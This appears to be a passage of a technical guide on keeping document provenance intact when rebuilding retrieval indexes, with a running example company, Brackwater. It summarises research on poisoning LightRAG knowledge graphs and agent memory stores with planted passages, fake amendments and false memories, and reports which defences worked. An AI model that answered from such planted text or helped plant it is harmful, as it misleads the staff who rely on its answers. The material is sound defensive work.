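Developers often build ingestion from open-source toolkits, whose defaults then determine some of these outcomes. LangChain's *How to reindex data to keep your vectorstore in-sync* describes how the toolkit's indexing interface tracks what it has already written. It uses a record manager, a small database that stores a hash, the time of writing and a source ID for each document. LangChain's current reference describes the same arrangement.

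The source ID comes from the document's metadata, so the developer has to put it there. The setting that specifies which metadata field the interface uses is optional, and LangChain leaves it empty by default. The record manager doesn't store the author, the route or the approval. If Brackwater rebuilds its index from the original documents, those fields come back only if the program that loads the documents supplies them again.

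Deletion is also off by default. LangChain offers an incremental cleanup, which removes old versions during the run, and a full cleanup, which deletes everything the loading program didn't return. Incremental cleanup needs a source ID because it replaces old text from the same sources as the new text. A page deleted from the wiki produces no new text, so its chunks would stay in the index. Full cleanup removes them, but only at the end of the run, and users may see duplicates until then. Full cleanup also depends on a complete load. If the wiki's server fails halfway through and the program treats the half it received as the whole wiki, the cleanup deletes the other half from the index.

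LangChain hashes the metadata along with the text. This protects provenance in one respect, because identical sentences with different source fields get different hashes and both stay in the index. If a developer leaves the metadata out, the hashes match, and according to the source code, LangChain keeps only the first document.

The same design makes correcting a record risky. Suppose Brackwater changes the label on 5,000 wiki pages from "internal" to "unknown". Every hash changes, so the interface treats all 5,000 as new documents. With cleanup off, the index would contain each page twice, once under each label, and a search could still return the copy marked "internal". A field for the time of ingestion would be worse, because its value changes on every run. An hourly connector would add 24 copies of each page a day, so that field belongs in the separate log.

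The default hashing algorithm is SHA-1, for which researchers have built pairs of different files with the same hash. An operator who wants to use the hashes as evidence should choose SHA-256, which is one of the options. But the switch changes every hash, so it needs a cleanup as well. (Cleanup relies on comparing times. LangChain warns that a second run started immediately after the first may fail to remove old content, which it considers unlikely in real use. A script that tests edits in quick succession is more likely to run into it.)

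For LlamaIndex, another toolkit, *Ingestion Pipeline* describes a store that maps each document ID to a hash. If a known ID arrives with a new hash, the pipeline processes the document again and replaces the old version in the index. If the hash is the same, the pipeline skips the document, according to *Ingestion Pipeline + Document Management*. The store is optional, and without an attached index the pipeline can only check for repeated inputs.

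This works only if the loading program gives each page the same ID every time. If it generates a random ID on each run, the pipeline treats the page as a new document and does not remove the old chunks. The operator must also save the store between runs. Of the three strategies LlamaIndex lists for handling duplicates, only "upserts_and_delete" removes documents that no longer exist at the source.

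Neither toolkit's hash includes the embedding model. If Brackwater changes the model and runs the usual job, both will find the old hashes and skip every page. LangChain's force_update setting is meant for this case and rewrites documents even if the record manager already lists them. Under LlamaIndex's documented rule, the operator would have to start with an empty store.

| | LangChain | LlamaIndex |
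|---|---|---|
| Remembers between runs | Hash, time of writing, source ID | Document ID and hash |
| Developer has to supply | The source and every other provenance field | The same ID on every run, and every other provenance field |
| Removes text whose source page has gone | Only with full cleanup | Only with "upserts_and_delete" |
| Unchanged text, new embedding model | Skipped unless force_update is on | Skipped while the old hash is in the store |

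Companies that use a hosted service, such as Azure AI Search or Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases, need to find out the same four facts about their own configuration. The quickest way is to index one document with every provenance field filled in, rebuild the index, and compare the document's records from before and after the rebuild.

### Descriptions without a source in LightRAG

Indexing can also lose provenance the first time a document is processed. LightRAG, an open-source system, builds a knowledge graph alongside its chunks. A language model reads each chunk, picks out entities such as "escape stair" and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. If several documents mention the same entity, LightRAG merges their descriptions of it into one. When a user asks a question, the prompt includes both chunks and descriptions.

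*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a master's thesis dated November 2026, tests this system on official guidance to the UK's building regulations. Its author, Yingyan He, indexed two long documents as 850 chunks, from which the model extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. The author then wrote 150 questions, mostly about specific values such as the minimum width of a stair. An attack counted as successful only if, in at least two of three runs, the answer contained the attacker's value, left out every correct value and was not a refusal.

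The thesis compares four attacks:

- The first was modelled on PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages per question. It succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%.
- An attack on the graph planted false relations around entities that appear in several parts of the regulations. It succeeded on 22 questions with the same number of passages, although the thesis had predicted that it would do better than the first.
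- Fake notices of a 2026 amendment changed one value each. There were only three of them, but all 18 answers repeated the false value and presented it as current.
- An attacker who knew the defences rewrote the planted texts to evade them, and gained nothing.

The 22% is far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported, partly because the true value often stayed in the prompt. The system retrieved the planted text almost every time, even when only one passage was planted, but it cited genuine passages alongside it. The strict scoring rule also misses some damage. With five planted passages, about 60% of answers lacked the correct value, whether or not they gave the attacker's value instead. When the planted text was a fake amendment, most answers counted as correct or partly correct because they gave the old value before saying it had been superseded.

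### The approved list and the amendment that got past it

The most effective defence in the thesis was a list of approved files and their hashes. The filter gives each chunk a trust score:

S_trust = w₁ × S_source + w₂ × S_hash − w₃ × S_new

S_source is 1 if the chunk's file is on the list, S_hash is 1 if the document's hash matches, and S_new is 1 if the filter can't trace the chunk to the list. Otherwise each is 0. An approved chunk scored 2 and a planted one −1. The filter adds this score to the chunk's similarity to the question and subtracts points for unusual text. Planted chunks ranked so low that none reached the model.

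He tested the filter against the graph attack on 72 questions. The attack's success rate per answer fell from 15.7% to 2.3%, and the share of correct answers rose from 42% to 86%, without any refusals. On a clean index, the filter didn't change accuracy, but another version of the test for unusual text lowered it by 32 percentage points. A second defence, which compared relations in the graph with a table of official values, had no measurable effect. A third checked each sentence of the answer against its citations, and refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions and most of the harmless ones. This was partly a provenance problem, since LightRAG cites whole files and the checker had to compare each sentence with many unrelated chunks.

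The filter was also likely to exclude genuine documents that nobody had approved. To measure this drawback, He indexed a real 2026 amendment and wrote 20 questions that depended on it.

| Amendment | Correct answers, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Not indexed | 3 |
| Indexed, but not on the approved list | 17 |
| Indexed and on the approved list | 16 |

If the filter had worked as intended, the middle row would have been close to 3. He then captured the prompts three times for each of the 16 questions where the amendment had distinctive wording. That wording appeared among the graph descriptions for 14 of the 16, and never among the chunks. The filter had removed the amendment's chunks, but LightRAG had already merged the amendment's content into descriptions that don't record which document they came from.

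Planted text took the same path. With the filter on, the graph attack still succeeded in five of 216 answers, none of which cited a planted chunk. He captured the prompts for two such questions from a later run, and both contained the false claim in the descriptions.

The thesis therefore recommends checking documents before indexing, which would keep unapproved text out of the graph. That doesn't help with a document that someone approves and later withdraws. To handle withdrawals, the system has to keep a list of every chunk that contributed to each description, and rewrite the description when one of those chunks is removed. The description of a common entity such as "fire door" could draw on dozens of documents, so the list might be long and the rewriting frequent.

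A smaller test in the thesis shows that missing version data can lead to errors even without an attacker. The system was asked two questions about which official document a value belonged to, on three indexes of different sizes, and never named the right one. On the two larger indexes, one of five answers also presented a rule as current when it had not yet come into force. The thesis links the wrong attributions to the lack of edition data in the chunks and descriptions.

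All the thesis's results on attacks and defences come from one version of LightRAG and one language model. They also come from one curated index of two documents, except for nine of the 18 answers about fake amendments, which came from an index of 70 documents. In a larger collection, more genuine text would compete with the planted passages. The thesis captured prompts for only 18 questions, so nobody knows how often descriptions carry unapproved text in general. It also didn't rebuild the index. Judging from how LightRAG works, a rebuild from the same files would presumably merge the descriptions again, with the same loss.

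### What a VectorPin signature covers

An administrator or an intruder who can write to the index directly can also edit the provenance record. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) surveyed six vector databases and one search library and found that none had a built-in way to verify where a stored vector came from. The paper is mainly about insiders who hide stolen data in the vectors' numbers. It proposes a defence, VectorPin, that attaches a signed record to each vector.

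The embedding service signs the record, called a pin, with a private key as soon as the model has produced the vector. Anyone with the public key can then check the pin. These are its main signed fields, with the changes that would make each one out of date:

| Signed field | What it fixes | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| source_hash | The exact text that the model converted | An edit, a new text extractor, new chunk boundaries |
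| model | The name of the embedding model | A new embedding model |
| vec_hash | Every number in the vector | A new embedding model, or any tampering |
| vec_dim | How many numbers the vector has | A model with longer or shorter vectors |
| ts | The time of signing | Nothing, though a new pin has a new time |
| extra | Optional entries, such as a record ID | Any change to those entries |

A new embedding model turns the same sentence into different numbers, so the old vec_hash no longer matches and the check reports tampering. The signature covers the hash in the pin, so the embedding service has to sign every vector again, and Brackwater needs the signing key for each of these rebuilds. If the chunks stay the same, the old and new pins share a source_hash, which an auditor can use to confirm that the new vector represents the same text.

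The new signature protects whatever the record contains when the service signs it. VectorPin has no standard fields for the author, the route or the approval, so the operator has to put them in "extra". If a rebuild drops the approval before the service signs, the new pin will be valid even though the approval is missing. A careful rebuild would check each old pin, then copy its "extra" entries, before creating the new one.

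Wanger allows a quick check of the signature alone when a user asks a question, and a full check during an audit, when the operator also supplies the text, model and vector. If a faulty import copied the old pins next to the new vectors, the quick check would pass all of them because their signatures are still valid, and only a full check would find the mismatch.

The full check also requires the database to return the exact vector values. In Wanger's tests, Qdrant returned the original vectors even when it searched with compressed ones. The FAISS library with product quantisation, a stronger form of compression, returned only approximations, whose hashes would not match.

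A valid pin, like a valid RAGShield signature, doesn't show that the text is true or that the key hasn't been compromised. Wanger acknowledges both limits and recommends separate controls for the steps before embedding.

A pin would also still pass if someone copied it, with its text and vector, from one collection to another. To prevent that, Wanger reserves three names within "extra" for the collection, the record and the customer. Brackwater should use them, but many rebuilds give records new IDs, which would then be another reason to sign again.

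When a full check fails, Wanger recommends removing the record from search until someone re-ingests the source. This is proportionate after an attack on a few vectors, but if Brackwater changed its embedding model and forgot to renew the signatures, the rule would remove every record.

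## Testing whether provenance survives re-indexing

Brackwater can test how a rebuild affects its provenance records before anyone searches the new index. A tester plants documents of known origin and trust level, exports their provenance records, rebuilds the index, and traces every new chunk to its source. Most of the work is preparation, because the tester must know where each piece of text came from without relying on the records under test.

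### Documents with a known origin

Each canary in the access test had one marked sentence. After a rebuild with smaller chunks, most chunks of a longer document wouldn't contain it. Documents for this test need a different invented fact every sentence or two, so that almost any chunk includes at least one. A script can generate these documents. The tester keeps an answer key outside the index, listing the page, revision, author, route, approval and trust label for every fact. If a chunk contains facts from two documents, the tester can use the key to identify both.

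Suppose Brackwater has three trust labels, which are, from highest to lowest, official policy, staff-written and outsider. It plants 200 test documents by their normal routes and includes the cases most likely to go wrong:

- policy pages that human resources approved, some with a later edit that nobody approved
- customers' attachments that the helpdesk tool saves to the shared drive
- chat threads between an employee and a contractor
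- the same sentence in a web form and in the policy folder
- PDFs whose author property falsely names the finance director
- pages that the tester deletes before the rebuild

The test has seven steps:

1. Plant the documents in a copy of the system and wait until they are searchable.
2. Delete the pages chosen for deletion and confirm that searches no longer find them.
3. Freeze the sources, and save a snapshot of the sources, the index and any separate logs.
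4. Export every chunk with its record, and compare the records with the key.
5. Make one change and rebuild the index.
6. Export the chunks again, find the invented facts in each one, and compare its record with the key.
7. Restore the snapshot before the next run.

Freezing the sources prevents false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide, warns that a check made only when indexing begins misses files that change during the build. The comparison in step 4 finds errors from the first ingestion. If a customer's PDF was already labeled "staff-written" before the rebuild, a tester who compared only the old and new records would see no change and pass it.

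Brackwater's genuine pages have no invented facts, but the tester can search archived copies of the sources for each new chunk's exact text. Matching by similarity finds more links but can link a chunk to the wrong source. Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, tested both methods on training data after editing 10% of the lines, deleting some and adding others. Exact hashes recovered 85–87% of the links to the original records, and adding vector similarity brought the total to 96–98%. Those rates count every recovered link, right or wrong. The tool accepted a cosine similarity of 0.85, and Patil's altered tax passages scored far higher against the originals. A tester matching by similarity could therefore trace a poisoned copy to the genuine page and give the copy that page's label.

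### Nine separate runs

The tester starts each run from the same snapshot and makes only one change, to tell which change caused an error. In some runs, the correct record differs from the original.

| Run | Correct result | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rebuild | Every record is the same, apart from the time of ingestion | Sources or labels differ between two builds of the same text |
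| Edit to one page | That page has a new revision and author, and no approval | The old approval stays on the new text |
| New chunk sizes | The new chunks lead to the same pages and revisions | Old chunks stay searchable, or a mixed chunk takes one author's label |
| New embedding model | Only the vectors and the model's name change | The job skips unchanged pages or drops fields |
| Full re-crawl | Routes and approvals survive, and deleted pages stay out | The connector's account becomes the author |
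| File copied by another user | The copier is the submitter, and the original author and label remain | The file takes the copier's label |
| Export and import | Every field arrives, and blanks stay "unknown" | Renamed fields vanish, or blanks become "internal" |
| Restored backup | Deletions and label changes made after the backup still apply | Deleted pages and old labels come back |
| Interrupted job | The job reports a failure, and a second run completes the index | A partial index passes as complete |

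The unchanged rebuild comes first because the other runs can't be interpreted if the pipeline can't reproduce its own records. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, chunking each document twice without editing it and treating any difference as a pipeline failure.

Records should match exactly, but vectors may need a small tolerance. *Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) compared two indexes of the same documents in HippoRAG 2, a system that searches a graph of facts. Sixteen of the similarity weights differed by about 0.0000001 because the software had calculated the embeddings in different batches. A difference that small could cause a VectorPin hash to fail, because the hash covers every number in a vector.

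An edit and a change of chunk size need separate runs because even a tiny edit can move many chunk boundaries. Bian and colleagues measured how much text a pipeline has to re-embed after real edits to Wikipedia articles. With fixed-size chunks, the average was 57% in English and 68% in Chinese. In one article, an edit to 0.13% of the text forced the pipeline to re-embed 49% of it, compared with 8% when the chunks followed paragraphs. If Brackwater stores approvals under each chunk's hash, correcting a typo could therefore erase the approval of unchanged text. The tester should put the edit near the top of a long page, where it can move the most boundaries.

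The copied file is the hardest case because there may be no link between a file an employee uploads by hand and its original. If there is none, this run will fail every time unless the rule gives hand-uploaded files a low-trust label until someone confirms their origin.

To test the import, the tester should load the same export twice. The design document for *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that records what AI agents do, specifies that a second import replaces the first import's links instead of adding to them. A vector index needs the same property, or every repeated import will leave duplicate chunks.

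For the backup run, the tester makes a backup, deletes one document, withdraws approval for another, and restores the backup. Xu and colleagues require the system to keep its deletion markers for as long as old copies exist, and to apply them during every restore and rebuild. Deleted content can also remain in the database's files. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports a test in which the database's interface hid 500 deleted records, but all 500 vectors were still readable in storage.

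An interrupted indexing job can look successful. After a timeout in Allu's first attempt to index documents with LightRAG, the software returned normally with only 31% of the chunks indexed. The tester should stop the job at several points, including after the pipeline adds new chunks but before it removes the old ones.

### Six measures

The tester calculates six figures for each run.

| Measure | What it counts |
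|---|---|
| Share with a source | Chunks whose record names any source, divided by all chunks |
| Share with the correct source | Chunks whose record names the page and revision in the key, divided by all chunks |
| Labels raised | Chunks with a higher label than their true origin allows |
| Labels lowered | Chunks with a lower label than their true origin allows |
| Orphaned chunks | Searchable chunks whose source no longer exists or has a newer revision |
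| Deleted items that return | Documents deleted before the rebuild that a search finds afterwards |

A source record is correct only if it leads to the right revision. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026) observes that evaluations of RAG usually check whether a cited passage supports the answer, but not whether the citation leads back to the exact page and edition. At Brackwater, a link to the current expenses page doesn't help an investigator who needs the version with the false deadline.

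Orphans need their own count because their provenance records can be accurate. A leftover chunk may be correctly recorded as coming from revision 16, but it shouldn't be searchable after revision 17 replaces that revision. Some services leave orphans by design. According to Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage*, documents deleted before the operator sets up a deletion policy stay in the index, even if the operator adds the policy later and resets the indexer. Microsoft suggests building a new index instead. Chunking can also interfere with deletion. In *Azure AI Search native soft delete doesn't work when chunk skill added*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, one user (Cherny, 2024) suspected that the service couldn't match a deleted file to its chunks because their keys had an added suffix.

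After a rebuild, the tester searches for the deleted document's invented facts to see whether its text has returned. Looking up a deleted chunk's old ID wouldn't show this, since a rebuild can assign new IDs. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) argues that deletion has to be judged by the passages a search returns. An empty result could also mean that search is broken, so the check needs a second document that should still appear. *AuthorityLens* (2026) includes such a control record in its deletion task for AI agents.

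The shares are percentages of the chunks present in the index, so a partial index can score perfectly. An index with only 31% of its chunks, all with correct records, would have 100% correct sources and no raised labels. The tester also has to check that every document in the key is in the index.

### Raised, mixed and missing labels

A raised label is the most serious of these errors because it gives untrusted text an authority its author never had. If Brackwater's assistant prefers official policy, an outsider's sentence labeled as official policy can displace the genuine rule. Filters for outside text will also let it through. The error can go unnoticed for a long time because the assistant still returns a fluent answer and cites a source that looks official.

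People are more likely to notice a lowered label, for example when the assistant stops finding the holiday policy. But a lowered label can still do harm, because if the official expenses page loses its label and drops out of the results, the intern's page may be the only one left.

A chunk with text from several origins should take the lowest trust label among them. If the majority label applied instead, an attacker could surround one false sentence with nine copied from official pages, and the whole chunk would count as official. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents' tool calls, which take the minimum trust level of any data they derive from. It suggests that raising the level afterwards should be an explicit, auditable step.

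The rule could also let an outsider demote an official page by adding a comment to it. Starting a new chunk wherever the label changes avoids this. When larger chunks combine official and outside text, the lower label is correct, so the tester has to work out the expected label from the facts in the new chunk instead of copying it from the old one.

Giving unlabeled content the lowest level of trust also protects against attackers. An attacker may be able to make a provenance label go missing, perhaps by using an unusual file type, and would benefit if the system treated unlabeled content as internal.

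### How a 95% score hides 14 raised labels

In a hypothetical run, re-indexing Brackwater's 200 test documents with smaller chunks increases the number of chunks from 1,000 to 1,180. Of the new chunks, 1,121 (95%) have a recorded source, and 1,098 (93%) have the correct one. No old chunks remain, and no deleted documents reappear. The table breaks down the new chunks by their true origin.

| True origin | Chunks | Correct source | Wrong source | No source |
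|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 140 | 108 | 14 | 18 |
| Brackwater's staff | 1,040 | 990 | 9 | 41 |
| **Total** | **1,180** | **1,098** | **23** | **59** |

Fourteen chunks written by outsiders have the wrong source in the new index, and all of them are labeled staff-written or official. They make up only 1.2% of the index but one in ten of the outsiders' chunks. The second figure is the useful one, because staff text can't gain trust by being mislabeled as other staff text of the same rank.

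The 95% figure includes all 14 chunks because each of their records names a source. The figure could also rise while the pipeline got worse. If an import filled in the 59 missing sources with "company wiki" and the missing labels with "staff-written", the share of chunks with a source would rise to 100%, but the number of raised labels would also rise, from 14 to 32, or 23% of the outsiders' text.

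Of the nine staff chunks with a wrong source, four have a lower label than they should and five have the right label. The 41 staff chunks with no source also drop to the lowest label, for a total of 45 lowered labels. The five with the right label still matter during a clean-up, because someone who deletes everything from a bad source would miss them or delete the wrong text.

A run with no raised labels would be encouraging but limited evidence, because the 140 chunks from outsiders come from 24 documents, and chunks from one document tend to fail together. By the earlier calculation for zero successes, the error rate could still be as high as 12% if none of the 24 documents had an error. Brackwater should plant more outside documents, even if most of its real content comes from staff.

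### What researchers have measured

Brackwater's figures are invented, and no published study appears to have measured how much provenance survives when an operator rebuilds an ordinary vector index. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 118 papers on protecting RAG systems by what each one measured, using searches up to July 2026. Their seven categories include leaked text, blocked access, and one that combines resistance to poisoning with the attribution of answers, but none covers whether provenance survives a rebuild. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists a need for research on retrieval that keeps provenance through embedding and into the prompt.

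Studies of changing the embedding model tend to report speed and search quality. Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair*, moved indexes between 16 models, testing all 240 ordered pairs. Their method built the new index a median of 16.7 times faster, and searches lost a median of one percentage point of recall, the share of the right results that a search finds. Neither measurement would detect a loss of provenance, even if every author field in the new index were blank.

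Data-lineage research tracks data through processing steps, often at the level of whole tables or files. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) describes a system at Meta that covers billions of nodes but excludes anything smaller than a dataset. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) measures how much memory and time provenance takes. Xue's tool follows individual records through changes to their text, but it does so for training data, and its recovery test doesn't cover trust labels.

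Allu's test comes closest to checking whether provenance survives re-indexing. He indexed 11,402 passages in Lightfoot, his own graph-based system, then deleted 10% of them and compared the result with a fresh index of the remaining 10,262. Every table matched, including 94,032 links between facts and their sources. HippoRAG 2 also matched a fresh index on that collection, apart from tiny differences in weights.

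He then built a collection of 160 passages with nearly identical customer and order names, and deleted every fourth one. HippoRAG 2 had 7,558 links between similar names afterwards, compared with 8,123 in a fresh index, because it keeps only a limited number of neighbours for each name and didn't replace the deleted ones. A test on varied text would have missed this, so Brackwater's test documents should include near-duplicates such as part numbers.

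Of the 17 open-source graph systems Allu reviewed, five can delete a document, and none has documentation or tests showing whether the result equals a fresh index. His own test is a limited guide to provenance. Both builds reused the language model's stored output, so the test couldn't show what happens when the model extracts different facts the second time. It also didn't include trust labels, approvals or copied files.

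### From the index to the prompt

A correct provenance field in the index is useless if the software drops it before the model answers. Many systems add a reranking step, in which a second model rescores and reorders the retrieved chunks. The tester should save each step's output for the same question to see where the field is lost.

| Step | How provenance can get lost | What to check |
|---|---|---|
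| Search | The query requests only the text, or a filter reads a field's old name | Each result has its source and label |
| Reranking | The code reorders the text but leaves the labels in their old order | Each label still matches the invented facts beside it |
| Prompt | The template has no line for the label, or a length limit cuts it off | The saved prompt contains the right label for each chunk |
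| Citation | The link opens a copy or a newer revision | The link leads to the revision the text came from |

Each test question should retrieve both official and outside text. If all five results come from outsiders, swapping their labels changes nothing, so the tester can't detect the swap.

Some failures are so rare that finding them takes hundreds of queries. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated bugs in the filters that keep different teams' documents apart, and text leaked in 0.2% of 1,000 queries. A tester who ran 20 queries would miss a fault that rare about 96% of the time. A trust filter in the same part of the software could fail the same way.

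The tester also has to confirm that the check ran. A separate evaluation paper, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), withdrew an earlier claim that the system had linked all 20 agent runs to the runs that started them, because the query behind that claim had failed.

A correct answer isn't sufficient evidence that provenance survived, either. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) found that an ordinary RAG system and one with stricter record-keeping both chose the right action in every scenario, but differed in whether they cited records that had no authority over the decision.

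Even a label that reaches the prompt may have no effect on the model. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave models risky requests accompanied by a claim of authorisation, and varied whether a note marked the claim as unverified. Without the note, Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate rose from 5% to 60%. Mistral-7B approved everything with or without it. The study tested decisions about actions, not answers from documents, but its results are a good reason to have software enforce the important restrictions before the prompt reaches the model.

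### Release criteria

Brackwater can build the new index beside the old one and keep staff on the old one until the new one passes the tests. Microsoft's *Update or rebuild an index in Azure AI Search* describes how to switch with an alias, a fixed name that applications use for whichever index is current. The thresholds below are suggestions, and the last column applies them to the run with 14 raised labels.

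| Criterion | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison read every record | Yes | Pass |
| Every expected document is present | Yes | Pass |
| Labels raised | 0 | Fail: 14 |
| Deleted items that return | 0 | Pass |
| Orphaned chunks | 0 | Pass |
| Correct source | At least 99% | Fail: 93% |
| Labels lowered | At most 1%, and none on official policy | Fail: 45, or 3.8% |
| Correct label in the saved prompt | Every test question | Not yet run |

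The release should stop if any result is missing. Otherwise, a script that can't read the export might report zero raised labels, and the index would go live unchecked. Brackwater can tolerate a few lowered labels because someone can correct them after the release, but a raised label could mislead staff as soon as the index is live.

Running all nine tests for every release would take too long for most companies. The unchanged rebuild and the prompt check are quick enough to run each time, and the others can wait for a related change or a fixed date. Deciding what counts as related is difficult. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) notes that reusing an old result safely requires complete information about what it depends on, and that this information is often wrong. For example, a new version of the text extractor can affect approvals, though the two seem unrelated, because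 handling spaces differently changes every content hash.

When a run fails, the tester should group the bad records by route before anyone corrects them. If all 14 raised labels belong to attachments that the helpdesk tool copied, the tool needs to pass on the ticket number. Editing the 14 labels by hand would let this index pass the test, but the next rebuild would raise them again.

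## Using provenance to rank and remove content

Suppose Brackwater has repaired the helpdesk tool so that every chunk in its index has the right trust label. The labels don't affect answers until the search software uses them. It can exclude chunks with low-trust labels, reduce their scores, or cap how many reach the model. The table compares these options for a search that returns five chunks.

| Use of the label | Rule | An official page has the answer, and an outsider has planted a false one | Only an outsider's document has the answer |
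|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Return no outsiders' chunks | The planted text never reaches the model | The assistant can't answer |
| Score adjustment | Give outsiders' chunks a lower score | The planted text still ranks first if it matches the question much better | The answer drops out if enough staff chunks match almost as well |
| Cap | Return at most one outsider's chunk | The planted text can take one place | The answer can take that place |

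Excluding outside content suits the question about expense claims, because no outsider should be setting Brackwater's filing deadline. It doesn't suit a question about a supplier's valve, because the manual came from outside the company. Score adjustment could be a compromise, but its size is hard to get right. In a 2026 test, one setting did almost nothing, and another removed nearly every correct answer when the evidence had a low label.

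### The effect of 360 false memories

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests score adjustment in Aegis, an open-source memory store for AI agents. Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, which develops Aegis, but most of the results are unfavourable to the product, so bias in its favour is less of a worry.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark where the answer to each question is somewhere in about 50 chat sessions. Aegis stored every exchange between user and assistant as a separate memory and retrieved 15 memories per question. A language model answered from those memories and was told to say if they didn't contain the answer. It answered 85.0% of a sample of 120 questions correctly.

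For each question, another model then wrote a false answer and three short chat exchanges that stated it in the question's wording. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the false memories gave the number as 15. The texts contained no instructions, and nobody tested or refined them against the search step. The 360 false memories made up only about 1.2% of the store, but accuracy fell to 30.0%. A false memory ranked first for every question, and false memories filled three of the 15 retrieved places.

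Aegis scans each memory before storing it, and the scanner rejected none of the 360. It rejected 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges because they seemed to contain leaked passwords. In a separate test, the same scanner caught 83% of hidden instructions, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. (The abstract pairs the 83% with a rate of 1.5%, which comes from a version without the final language-model check.) But like Rai's detector, it looks for instructions, and an ordinary sentence with a wrong number doesn't contain any.

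### How much similarity a label can cancel

Aegis gives each memory a score that adds up several weighted terms:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

Similarity is the cosine between the memory and the question. Trust is 0.7 for memories from internal channels and 0 for those from untrusted ones. The weights w_s and w_t determine how much each term counts. All the false memories were labeled untrusted, and the genuine chats were labeled internal.

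Suppose the other terms are equal. The false memory then outranks the genuine one when

w_s × s_false > w_s × s_genuine + w_t × 0.7

Subtracting w_s × s_genuine from both sides and dividing by w_s gives

s_false − s_genuine > w_t × Δprior / w_s

where Δprior is the difference between the two trust values, here 0.7. The right-hand side is the margin, the largest lead in similarity that the label can cancel. (The sentence introducing this formula in the paper has the inequality reversed, though the paper's conclusions use it correctly.)

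| Setting | Margin | Accuracy with the poison | False memory ranked first | False share of retrieved memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust term off | 0 | 30.0% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Shipped: w_s = 0.60, w_t = 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175 | 31.7% | 87% | 20.0% |
| Raised: w_s = 0.45, w_t = 0.35 | 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544 | 47.5% | 2% | 8.8% |

In the toy example at the start, the planted expenses chunk led the genuine one by 0.17. The shipped margin is 0.175, so the genuine chunk would narrowly have ranked first. Karunanidhi's false memories, which were written to resemble the questions, led by 0.32, far more than the margin. The shipped setting improved accuracy by less than two percentage points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.80).

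The table also shows why ranking a genuine memory first isn't enough. At the shipped setting, a genuine memory came first for 13% of questions, but a fifth of the retrieved memories were still false. The model reads all 15 retrieved memories, so moving a false one from first place to second may change very little.

### How the higher weight hid the right answers

The raised setting has a margin of 0.544, which is larger than the false memories' lead. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, still far below 85%. In this first experiment, however, only the poison had the untrusted label, so the label identified it perfectly. Karunanidhi therefore built two more stores in which some genuine chats also had that label.

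In the first, Corpus M, about 19% of the store was genuine conversation that was labelled untrusted and contained none of the answers. Against the same kind of poison, the raised setting increased accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%. Karunanidhi warns that this result overstates the defence's benefit, because the setting also removed irrelevant chats that would have lowered accuracy.

Corpus N contained no poison, but the chats with the right answers were labeled untrusted. With the trust term off, the model answered 85.8% of questions correctly. With the trust term at the raised setting, accuracy fell to 4.2% (five of 120 questions), and the search step returned no memories containing an answer. In 96% of cases the model said that it couldn't answer, which is safer than giving a false answer.

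The margin of 0.544 explains this result. Similarity can't exceed 1, so an untrusted memory can never outrank an internal one whose similarity is above 1 − 0.544 = 0.456. Most evidence doesn't match its question perfectly, so it ranks even lower. For example, an untrusted memory with a similarity of 0.70 ranks below every internal memory above 0.156. Each question had about 250 exchanges to search, and 15 of them above 0.156 were enough to fill all the places.

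The penalty also suppressed genuine text more than the attack. At the same raised setting, the false memories in the first experiment still took 8.8% of the retrieved places, or about 1.3 of 15, while the genuine untrusted evidence in Corpus N took none. The false memories had an advantage because an attacker writes text to match a question, unlike people chatting about their playlists.

A setting like this creates a new way to attack the store. Someone who can get a genuine document relabelled as untrusted can remove it from the answers without changing its text. A cautious employee could accidentally remove all the suppliers' manuals from the answers by giving them the lowest label.

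Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in such a formula is usable, because any weight that stops an attacker will also exclude genuine untrusted content. That is plausible, but the paper tests only two weights. A margin of 0.35 would exceed the measured lead of 0.32, and nobody has measured how much genuine evidence would survive it. An attacker who tested different wordings against the search step could probably get a bigger lead, which supports Karunanidhi's view. But the results come from one memory store, one embedding model and one answering model, and a different embedding model could spread the similarities differently.

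Brackwater can measure two similarity gaps before it chooses a weight. For each of 50 common questions, a tester writes a harmless text that closely matches the question and records how far its similarity score exceeds the genuine page's. For questions that only a supplier's document can answer, the tester records how far that document's score exceeds that of the fifth-best staff chunk. The margin that the weight gives staff content has to be larger than the first gap and smaller than the second. If planted texts lead by 0.32 and the supplier's manual leads by only 0.10, any weight large enough to stop the planted texts will also exclude the manual.

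### A cap on untrusted chunks

Karunanidhi proposes a cap instead, but has neither built nor tested one. To cap outsiders' chunks at one, Brackwater's software could fetch the 20 most similar chunks and work down the list. It would keep every staff chunk and the first outsider's chunk, skip any other outsiders' chunks, and stop once it had five chunks.

A cap works best against an attacker who relies on volume. PoisonedRAG, for example, filled almost every retrieval slot with planted texts. With a cap of one untrusted chunk and correct labels, at least four of the five chunks would come from trusted sources.

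A cap on passages does much less against an attack such as DenialRAG, whose single passage often prevailed over many genuine ones, because even a cap of one would let that passage through.

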